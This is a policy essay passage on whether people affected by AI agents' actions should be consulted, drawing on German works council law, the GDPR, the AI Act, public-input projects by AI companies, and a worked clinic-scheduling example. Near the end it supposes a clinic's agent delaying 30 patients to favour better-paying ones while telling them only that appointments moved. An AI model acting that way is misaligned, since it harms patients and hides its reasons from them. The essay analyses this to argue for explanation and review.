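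The courts have made this right broader than its wording. The Federal Labour Court applies it to any device suitable for monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way, according to *Can the works council act as an employer?*, an article by the law firm Noerr. Almost any AI system that logs what employees type into it could meet that test. The court treats the right as defensive, so if an employer decides to record working hours electronically, the council has a say in how.

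Courts can be asked to decide which body represents the staff. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, describes a case in which a local works council sought a ban on headsets its employer had introduced. The council argued that the headsets were suitable for monitoring, although the employer could not link a headset's use to a particular employee. The court found that the matter went beyond one branch and that the local council was not the responsible body.

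Section 90 covers AI by name but gives the council a weaker right. The employer must inform the council of plans for working procedures, "including the use of artificial intelligence", and consult it early enough for its objections to influence the plans. Section 90 gives the council no power to stop the employer from going ahead after consulting it.

The act deems expert help necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Without such help, a strong right may go unused. In Austria, employers need a works council's consent for control systems that touch on human dignity, but Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that councils and employees make limited use of the law, often because they lack expertise.

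The act also requires consultation on some individual decisions, which is closer to what people propose for AI actions. An employer must consult the works council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The council has three days to object to a dismissal without notice and a week to object to an ordinary one. If it does not respond within that week, the law treats it as having agreed, much as Massachusetts treats a permit as granted when a board misses its deadline.

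An employer can make an urgent hire or transfer before the council agrees, but it must tell the council immediately. If the council disputes the urgency, the employer must reverse the measure unless it asks the labor court for approval within three days. A similar rule could let an AI agent shut down a failing pump at once and leave objections until afterward, but it would be little use for actions that nobody can reverse.

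### Whether councils slow technology or change it

Case studies mostly show councils changing the terms on which employers use technology. At a German telecommunications company, the works council negotiated limits on the use of algorithms to manage call center staff. In an interview with the metalworkers' union IG Metall, a works council member said the council should accept help from robots that work alongside people but use co-determination to rule out monitoring from the start, because employees fear monitoring most. A union has good reason to publish cases that went well, so the interview is better evidence of what councils try to do than of how often they succeed.

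The larger comparisons give conflicting results on whether councils also reduce the amount of technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in a 2016 survey of German workplaces that those with a works council had less digital technology on average. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding jobs. Councils there seem to have welcomed machines that reduced physical strain.

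Economists who compared more than 21,000 workplaces across Europe found the opposite for digital monitoring. Workplaces with employee representatives were more likely to use it. Big firms are more likely to have both, which could explain the pattern, but the result was similar when the economists compared workplaces just above and just below the staff numbers at which national laws grant representation. They suggest that employees resist monitoring less when someone they elected can prevent its abuse.

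Both results can be true. For instance, a council might discourage software that replaces people while making employees more willing to accept software that watches them. Neither comparison measured how many weeks a council delays a system's introduction, so there is no figure to compare with the delays from discretionary review in Los Angeles.

### Current staff and job seekers

Job seekers do not elect the works council, and parts of the act favor people who already work for the company. The council can require the employer to advertise vacancies internally before filling them. In companies with more than twenty employees entitled to vote, the employer must also get the council's consent to each hire.

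The council may refuse a hire only on listed grounds. One is that the employer did not advertise the job internally after the council asked it to. Another is that the hire would probably lead to the dismissal of current employees, or otherwise harm them, without a good business or personal reason. Passing over an equally suitable fixed-term employee for a permanent job counts as harm. If the council refuses, the employer can ask the labor court to approve the hire instead.

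Suppose a warehouse is filling a permanent job and prefers an unemployed applicant to an equally suitable temporary employee. The council has grounds to refuse the hire, and nobody represents the applicant. This resembles a zoning hearing where the neighbors speak and the future tenants are unknown, except that here the law explicitly favors the temporary employee.

But the act also requires councils to look after some outsiders, by promoting equality between women and men in recruitment and the integration of people with severe disabilities. If an employer used AI to draft its guidelines for choosing among applicants, the guidelines would still need the council's approval. A council could use that power to remove a rule that unfairly excluded applicants, or to protect its own members' chances of promotion.

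The wording of a law cannot show how often works councils use it against job seekers. Boris Hirsch, Thorsten Schank and Claus Schnabel found in German employment records that workers were less likely to leave workplaces with a works council. When fewer workers leave, fewer jobs open up for job seekers, even if the council never refuses a hire. Whether job seekers lose overall also depends on how many new jobs these companies create, which the departure rate doesn't measure.

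Even less evidence exists on whether works councils favor current staff over job seekers when they negotiate about technology. A useful study would compare companies with and without works councils that introduced the same automated system, tracking existing employees' jobs and the number of people hired over the next few years. If councils protected current staff at the expense of job seekers, companies with councils would lay off fewer people and also hire fewer.

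### Asking data subjects "where appropriate"

The GDPR covers data subjects, meaning anyone whose personal data an organization handles, in the workplace or far outside it. Before using data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to their rights, an organization must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Article 35(9) requires it to "seek the views of data subjects or their representatives", but only "where appropriate".

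Most other GDPR rights, such as the right to see one's data or to object to its use, help people after the organization has made its plans. *Where are the Missing Data Subjects* (2024), a policy brief from SMIT, a research center in Brussels, points out that the organization has by then already judged the risks and balanced the interests. Article 35(9) could bring people in while the organization is still deciding whether to use the data.

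The organization makes the first judgment about whether asking is appropriate. Consultation must also not harm commercial or public interests or the security of the operation, so a company could argue that asking thousands of people about an unreleased product would reveal it to competitors.

Utrecht University's *10. Obtaining, Consulting, and Dealing with Data Subjects’ Views of the Processing* shows how an organization might apply the rule. It lets researchers skip consultation if it would take disproportionate effort, or if they can't reach people before a project starts. They can also get views from a representative group or an earlier survey. The university considers consultation unlikely to help with familiar activities such as ordering a pizza, but likely to be warranted when a project involves controversial subjects or uses data in ways people would not expect.

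That is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends heavily on who decides what people would expect. In the eviction example, the property company might consider it ordinary to use payment records to send notices, while the tenants, who know how often the records are wrong, might not. Even if the company asked for the tenants' views before adopting the software, it would not have to ask again before sending a particular batch of notices.

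### The AI Act's impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organizations to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

The organization must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also set out which groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the authority that supervises the market. It can complete every step without speaking to anyone in the groups it has identified.

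Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, checked whether any other part of the law filled this gap. They reviewed all 180 recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, and compared the twelve that described some form of participation between organizations and the people who use or are subject to their systems with the binding text. Recital 96 suggests that organizations "could involve relevant stakeholders" in the assessment, but recitals are not binding, and Article 27 omits this suggestion. The only article that explicitly calls for stakeholder participation concerns voluntary codes of conduct.

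The European Parliament's position before the final negotiations on the AI Act would have required employers to consult workers' representatives before using a high-risk system, according to the National Law Review. The Act as adopted requires employers only to inform them. German employees keep their stronger rights under the Works Constitution Act.

Article 27 does not apply yet. The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed that the change was in force by the end of July 2026. Systems intended for public authorities that are in use before the new date have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

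The Omnibus also lets organizations refer to their data protection assessments, or copy parts of them, in the new assessment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could narrow the new assessment to data protection risks. An insurance model that wrongly rates someone as a bad risk may harm them even if the insurer stored their data securely. The change could occasionally help, because an organization that had asked for people's views under the GDPR could reuse them.

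Nobody has yet had to comply with Article 27, so the best evidence on how it will work comes from impact assessments under other laws. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) reported that organizations tend to treat these assessments as paperwork, rely on closed questionnaires and involve affected groups little or not at all.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies, so a member state could require closer scrutiny before those bodies use a system. *Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory procedure that organizations could follow, partly because the EU's AI Office had not produced the template that the AI Act requires of it.

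### Asking a sample of the public

AI companies have also consulted people who have no legal right to be consulted. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 recruited samples of the public to comment on the general rules their models should follow. Neither exercise gave participants a say over the models' individual actions.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. For Collective Constitutional AI, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to recruit about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then wrote a public constitution from the statements that had broad support across different groups of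 voters.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

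When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added to its constitution a principle from the project on respect for disability rights. It did not replace its constitution with the public one.

OpenAI's collective alignment project asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices, rather than to write rules. In a report published in August 2025, OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, the company drafted possible changes and decided which to accept.

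It adopted some of them, mostly to clarify existing rules. It rejected a change that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of targeting people on a large scale. It postponed another that would have allowed erotica for adults, saying this needed more research.

Recruiting people this way avoids part of the problem with zoning hearings, because a renter who would not give up an evening to attend one may answer a survey if a company contacts her and pays her. But people can still decline, and neither sample had the weeks of study and discussion that a mini-public can offer.

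Both companies also kept the final decision, so the exercises were only consultation on Arnstein's ladder. Participants in the OpenAI project could help decide how a model should discuss eviction, but an agent would not have to consult them or the tenants before sending eviction notices.

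## Whether consultation over AI actions would be captured in the same way

Almost nobody yet has a right to be consulted before an AI agent acts, so no study appears to have measured who would use one. Whether a narrow group would capture such a right, using a procedure meant for everyone affected to tilt outcomes its own way, therefore has to be inferred, mostly from housing and partly from consultations on AI rules.

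*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 potential AI regulations in the United States. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the fear that companies control what regulators know through comments alone. But a small cluster of organizations made more than half of the citations to commenters' own work.

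*Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that individuals sent 36 percent of the responses to an Australian government call for comment on AI, and firms sent 23.7 percent. The mix of respondents varied widely among the three countries the paper compared, partly because their governments publicized the consultations differently.

Commenting on a national rule is still very different from objecting to a single action on a particular day. It is more useful to ask which conditions that helped neighbors at housing hearings would also hold for an AI agent's actions.

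### The conditions that favored neighbors

The losses from a new building were concentrated among its neighbors, while the people who would gain from it were scattered or unknown. Neighbors also found it easier to take part, could impose expensive delays, and in some cases came back hearing after hearing. The officials answered to them at elections and decided one site at a time.

Some AI actions divide gains and losses the way new housing does. If an agent reroutes a depot's night deliveries down one street, the people there lose sleep while thousands of customers get their parcels an hour earlier. But many actions, such as refusing a refund, affect only one person. Others cost a million people a cent each, so none of them has reason to speak. People can also change sides, because a customer whose parcel comes late today may gain from the same agent's routing tomorrow, whereas someone living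 next to a building site stays there for years.

The people who would benefit from an AI action can sometimes be identified in advance. A planning board can't know who will rent an apartment in three years, but an AI delivery agent works from a list of customers and could notify those who would gain as well as those who would lose. It could not use that list to reach beneficiaries who are not customers yet. A company's database includes only existing customers, much as the property tax list that Massachusetts towns use for their notices includes only existing property owners.

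For anyone on the list, taking part could require as little effort as answering a message. But the volume of messages would bring back some of the effort. An agent that took 1,000 actions a day, each with a three-day comment period, would always have 3,000 of them open for comment. Most people would stop reading, and those who kept up would have a lot at stake or software to read for them.

How much a delay matters depends on the action. A routine letter can usually wait a day, but an open appointment tomorrow morning is useless by the afternoon, so anyone who could delay a change that depends on it for a day would have a veto over that change. Principals could sometimes avoid the delay by splitting a large change into pieces too small to require consultation. If the right covered only AI, they could also give the job back to a clerk.

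Someone whose appointment is moved once by an AI agent has little reason to master the consultation procedure. Unions, trade associations and patient groups would learn it, and competitors might too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a rival's revenue among the things an agent's purchase order can change. If everyone affected had a right to be consulted, that rival could object just to slow the buyer down.

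The biggest difference may be who decides. Council members need votes, but a company's managers answer to its owners and can ignore objections that are unlikely to hurt sales or lead to a lawsuit. Public bodies and German employers are closer to the housing case, the latter because they must deal with works councils elected by current staff.

Consulting people about every action would also recreate the problem in Hankinson's thought experiment, in which each neighborhood refused homes that the whole city wanted. Consulting on every action is hard because there are so many, which pushes organizations toward general rules. But rules need exceptions, and arguments over who deserves one would bring back some case-by-case disputes.

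### Thirty booked patients and six hundred future ones

Suppose a clinic's AI agent finds a better way to schedule appointments. Thirty booked patients would each wait 14 days longer, a loss of 420 patient-days. Six hundred people whose doctors have not yet referred them would each be seen 2 days sooner, a gain of 1,200 patient-days. The clinic can consult the 30 but not the 600, because nobody knows yet who they are.

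The change saves 780 patient-days overall if every day of waiting is equally bad. It would do more harm than good if a day's delay hurt the booked patients more than about 2.9 times as much as it hurt the others. The clinic could give people a say in four ways.

| Design | Danger for the 30 | Danger for the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for those notified | Small, since they can refuse | One objection costs them 1,200 patient-days |
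| Comment by those notified | The clinic ignores them | The clinic hears only from the 30 |
| Rule set beforehand by a mini-public | The panel overlooks rare needs | Small, since the panel may include some of them |
| Compensation | Patients short of money accept a harmful delay | The clinic drops the plan to avoid paying |

If any one of the 30 patients could block the change, it would almost never happen. Even if each were 90 percent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 would agree would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent.

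If patients had a right to comment, the clinic might receive 30 complaints and no message of support. But it could also learn something missing from its records, such as that one patient's medicine runs out next week. It could then keep that patient's appointment where it is and go ahead with the rest of the plan. If the gains are spread evenly over the 30 moves, each move delays one patient by 14 days and saves future patients a total of 40 days. An exception is therefore worthwhile for any patient if a day's delay would do them at least nearly three times the usual harm.

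A mini-public would write the rule before anyone knew whose appointment would move. Someone who knew only that she would be one of the 630 people affected would have a 1 in 21 chance of waiting 14 days longer and a 20 in 21 chance of being seen 2 days sooner, for an average gain of about 1.2 days. The panel might allow such changes but forbid the agent to move the same person's appointment twice. But it could easily miss rare needs. If one resident in a hundred depends on a treatment that can't wait, a panel of 24 has about a 21 percent chance of including such a person.

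Compensating patients at $10 a day would cost $140 each, or $4,200 in all. That is $7 for each person who gains, but the clinic can't identify those people to bill them, so it would have to pay. If patients could refuse the offer, those with minor complaints might take the money while those in pain kept their appointments. London's estate ballots also suggest that people are less likely to block a change that gives them something. A doctor would still need to rule out dangerous delays, because a patient behind on the rent might accept one.

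The clinic could combine designs. A panel could set the rule, and patients could then report facts that justify an exception and be paid for the delay. This would protect the 30 without letting them make 600 other people wait.

### Who counts as affected

The philosophical case for consulting all 630 people rests on the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024) describe in *The All-Affected Principle* as the idea that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. They recount that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but almost at once noted its awkward results, for example that people who paid more tax might claim a bigger say.

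The philosopher Robert Goodin worked out how far the principle reaches in a 2007 article. According to a reader's notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2021), he argued that a vote can't be limited to the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. In the clinic, the 600 gain only if the change goes ahead, and a different plan would help different people.

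So Goodin concluded that the principle must cover everyone any possible outcome might affect. Someone must also choose which options to consider, and that choice could affect almost anyone. Applied fully, the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Since this is impossible, he suggested compensating affected people under international law instead.

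In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin argues that nearness was only a proxy for what matters, which is how often, how deeply and on how many subjects people affect one another. The 300-foot limit in the Massachusetts notice rule is such a proxy. It works tolerably well for shade and traffic, but an AI agent's effects may have nothing to do with distance, so there is no obvious radius for sending notices.

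Goodin also argues that people who keep facing the same disputes do better with standing rules than with a new negotiation each time. That favors the clinic's mini-public over 30 separate conversations. He would give everyone an equal vote on a body that handles many subjects, since people with little at stake in one decision will have more at stake in another. Stakes might not balance out this way on a panel that dealt only with appointments.

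*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) instead proposes giving people more weight in decisions that affect them more. If weight depended only on days, each booked patient would get seven times the vote of each future patient, and the future patients would still win by 74 percent to 26. But someone would have to measure the stakes, and Goodin warns that people asked to report their own would exaggerate to gain votes.

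In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) consider whose preferences should shape an AI model. They start with everyone the system will affect. Since a company can rarely ask them all, it could question a representative sample, chosen much like a citizens' assembly, or let people elect representatives.

They also show how people could game the process. Suppose three people rate a response from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the others to each give it a 6. If she answers honestly, the average is 5, but if she answers 0, it falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. Using the median removes this incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. In the clinic, though, a median rating of the harm from delay would ignore the one patient who truly can't wait along with the one who exaggerates.

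Conitzer and colleagues describe a way to consult people without delay. A model trained on people's past judgments would predict how a representative group would rate each possible response, and the system would pick the one the group is predicted to favor. An agent could do this before every action, but a clinic couldn't learn from such a simulation that a particular patient's medicine runs out on Tuesday.

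*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later research on combining conflicting judgments from the people who rate a model's responses. They explain that, under ideal conditions, a standard training method favors responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. Such research can improve a model's general behavior, but it doesn't identify whom a particular action would affect.

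### Speaking for people nobody can name

The clinic's 600 future patients are unidentified, but they already exist, and most of them probably live nearby. A lottery among residents can therefore include some of them, while a lottery among current patients would leave them out.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that "dedicated others" might represent those whose preferences are hard to obtain, such as small children. The clinic could appoint an advocate for future patients to estimate from past referrals how many people a change would help. Unlike a neighbor at a zoning hearing, she would have no personal stake, but the people she represented could not correct her. If the clinic chose and paid her, it might pick someone unlikely to cause trouble. Publishing her estimates and comparing them with actual waiting times would provide some check.

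People born long after a decision can't join a panel. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues against the usual view that we can affect people living several generations from now. If he is right, leaving them out does not violate the all-affected principle. But his argument gives no reason to ignore next year's patients, or the families looking for an apartment when a building opens.

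### Agents that bargain for people

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposes settling many of these disputes by bargaining instead of consultation. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbor could agree on a payment without a regulator. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal costs too much. Krier thinks personal AI agents could remove most of that cost.

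If residents disliked a proposed building, the developer's agent would look for a price that every homeowner would accept. To stop one owner from holding out for a very large payment, homeowners could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into a single offer that paid everyone the same amount.

Krier expects this to make honesty the best strategy, but that is hard to achieve if everyone must agree. If 39 of the 40 neighbors would accept $5,000 and one wants $8,000, the common price has to be $8,000. The holdout therefore gains by claiming $9,000 if the developer will still pay. Paying everyone the median demand removes his temptation to exaggerate, but he then receives $3,000 less than he thinks the building will cost him.

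Krier would also charge a fee to people who repeatedly demand too much, and make any group that blocks a project pay for what others lose. In the forty-neighbor example, the renters would lose $1 million if the building were blocked. Each neighbor would have to pay $25,000 to avoid a $5,000 loss, so the neighbors would let the building go ahead. This directly answers Olson's problem, in which a few people with a lot to lose defeat many people who would each gain a little. But it requires a reliable estimate of the renters' loss, and studies disagree even on whether a new building raises or lowers the cheapest rents nearby.

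The result also depends on who starts with the right. If the neighbors have the right to refuse the building, the developer has to pay them to allow it, but if the developer has the right to build, they have to pay the developer not to. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute at a low price because he needs the cash, and he would let existing law and democratic politics decide who starts with which rights. He suggests using equal votes to decide matters of community values such as neighborhood character, although his own example of a dispute over neighborhood character uses prices. He also warns that agents could produce "digital NIMBYism" on an enormous scale.

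Rich people could gain an advantage by having better agents. Krier argues that good agents will become cheap, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and that governments could give poorer people vouchers for them. A reader who replied to Krier's essay on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, feared that people with stronger agents would cheat the payment system and bribe its enforcers. Both views are predictions. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in digital markets, also predicts that results will depend partly on how capable the agents are.

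An unequal bargain can still lead to a sensible building. If each of the forty neighbors would accept $5,000 and the developer would pay each of them up to $10,000, evenly matched agents might settle on $7,500. A stronger agent for the developer might settle on $5,500, shifting $80,000 in total from the neighbors to the developer. Vouchers could narrow the difference in skill between agents, but a family that urgently needed money would still be in a weaker position.

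Weighting votes by stake raises a similar worry, since rich people own more things that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would have more influence, but reply that having a lot of money at stake does not always mean having a strong interest. They argue that a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life may outweigh a billionaire's loss on one investment.

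Another reader pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows how much people care. A board can infer that someone who gives up an evening for a hearing cares about the outcome, but it may not be able to infer this from an automatic bid. Krier's agents would instead have to report how strongly people felt and have some way to prove it.

Researchers and funders are beginning to explore such agents. In a program plan for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines them finding partners, negotiating and checking agreements on people's behalf. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment in which attendees' agents will negotiate community decisions.

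Another experiment, in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), has people help write a policy in three ways. They can join the discussion themselves, send an AI agent to represent them, or give an interview to an AI that then writes the policy alone. A study that offered these choices to people affected by a real decision, and recorded who took part and who gained, would test for capture far better than an analogy with zoning.

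### Data centers and opponents who may not own homes

Local fights over data centers, the buildings that hold the computers AI runs on, concern land rather than an agent's actions, but they raise the question of whether blocking requires homeowners. Opponents of the centers complain mainly about water use, electricity prices and noise, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Renters also pay for electricity and hear the cooling fans, so people can have plenty at stake without owning a house that might lose value.

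The article cites Data Center Watch's count of more than $162 billion in American data center projects delayed or blocked since 2023, including $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. At least 142 groups in 28 states were campaigning against large data centers. The total combines projects that may open late with projects that will never open, and it doesn't show how many opponents were renters.

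In Hamilton, Ontario, hundreds of people gathered in June 2026 to oppose an application to divide land, part of which might have held a data center. According to the law firm, the application technically met the criteria for approval, but the city's committee refused it. The developer appealed. Later that month another committee, made up of most of the city council, recommended a one-year freeze on data center development.

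Hamilton's opponents used a familiar kind of pressure, although the building was of a new kind. That fits the evidence from Massachusetts, where people's stake in a decision seemed to matter more than their age or sex. Some stakes may not be local. The law firm wonders whether fear of AI itself drives the opposition. If it does, people could object to an AI agent's actions even when those actions would never affect them.

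But a blocked data center is not necessarily evidence of capture. A data center that uses as much water as a small town may harm nearby residents, and a city may have good reason to refuse it even if most of the people who benefit from AI live elsewhere.

### When nobody is consulted

A group can capture a consultation procedure only if one exists. It may now be more common for an agent to act for its principal and for the other people affected to find out later, if at all. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it studied from AI agent systems. Those people rarely had notice, standing to object, a reference identifying the action, or a way to challenge it.

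An agent is useful partly because it is loyal to its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent must act only for the principal's benefit, and that the law adds some protections for third parties who deal with the agent. But many people affected by an AI agent never deal with it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect these bystanders.

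Suppose the clinic's agent instead delayed the same 30 patients by 14 days to make room for 30 people whose insurance paid more. If each of those people were seen 10 days sooner, total waiting would rise by 120 patient-days while the clinic earned more. The delayed patients would again be told only that their appointments had moved, so they could not tell whether they were waiting so that 600 people could be seen sooner or so that the clinic could earn more.

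A veto would stop both changes, losing 780 patient-days each time it blocked the useful one and saving 120 each time it blocked the harmful one. On those figures, a veto would be worthwhile only if more than 87 percent of the clinic's changes were harmful.

That percentage falls quickly as the harm grows. If a bad change did as much damage as 7,800 patient-days of waiting, the veto would be worthwhile once more than 9 percent of changes were bad. A veto therefore makes more sense against something as harmful as the demolition of Boston's West End.

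Courts and regulators might protect people without any consultation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls harm to people outside the delegation an externality, for which the usual remedies are regulation beforehand and liability afterward. But few patients would sue over a delay worth $140. It can also be hard to establish who caused the harm. A bad purchase might result from a vendor's misleading page, the search that found it, the model that relied on it, and the company that let the agent place orders without enough checking.

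Lawsuits also come too late when an agent repeats a mistake, as with the 400 eviction notices. For such errors, limiting how many actions an agent can take before a person checks them would probably do more good than a lawsuit or a hearing.

Consultation can also leave the principal's interest untouched. *Lost in Translation* argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI, even when they ask for comments. A company that is free to ignore the answers has even less reason to listen. So for private companies, the greater danger at present is probably that affected people have too little influence. A public clinic that gave its booked patients a veto would be more likely to repeat the problem with housing.

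A right to an explanation and a review could help the patients without letting them block the change. The clinic's message could explain why the appointment moved, estimate how many people would gain and lose, and include a reference number. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that a system can have controls while it runs and a complaints channel afterward, with nothing linking the two to the same action. A patient could use the reference number to ask a health regulator to examine that change. The regulator would need access to the agent's records and the power to make the clinic restore the appointments.
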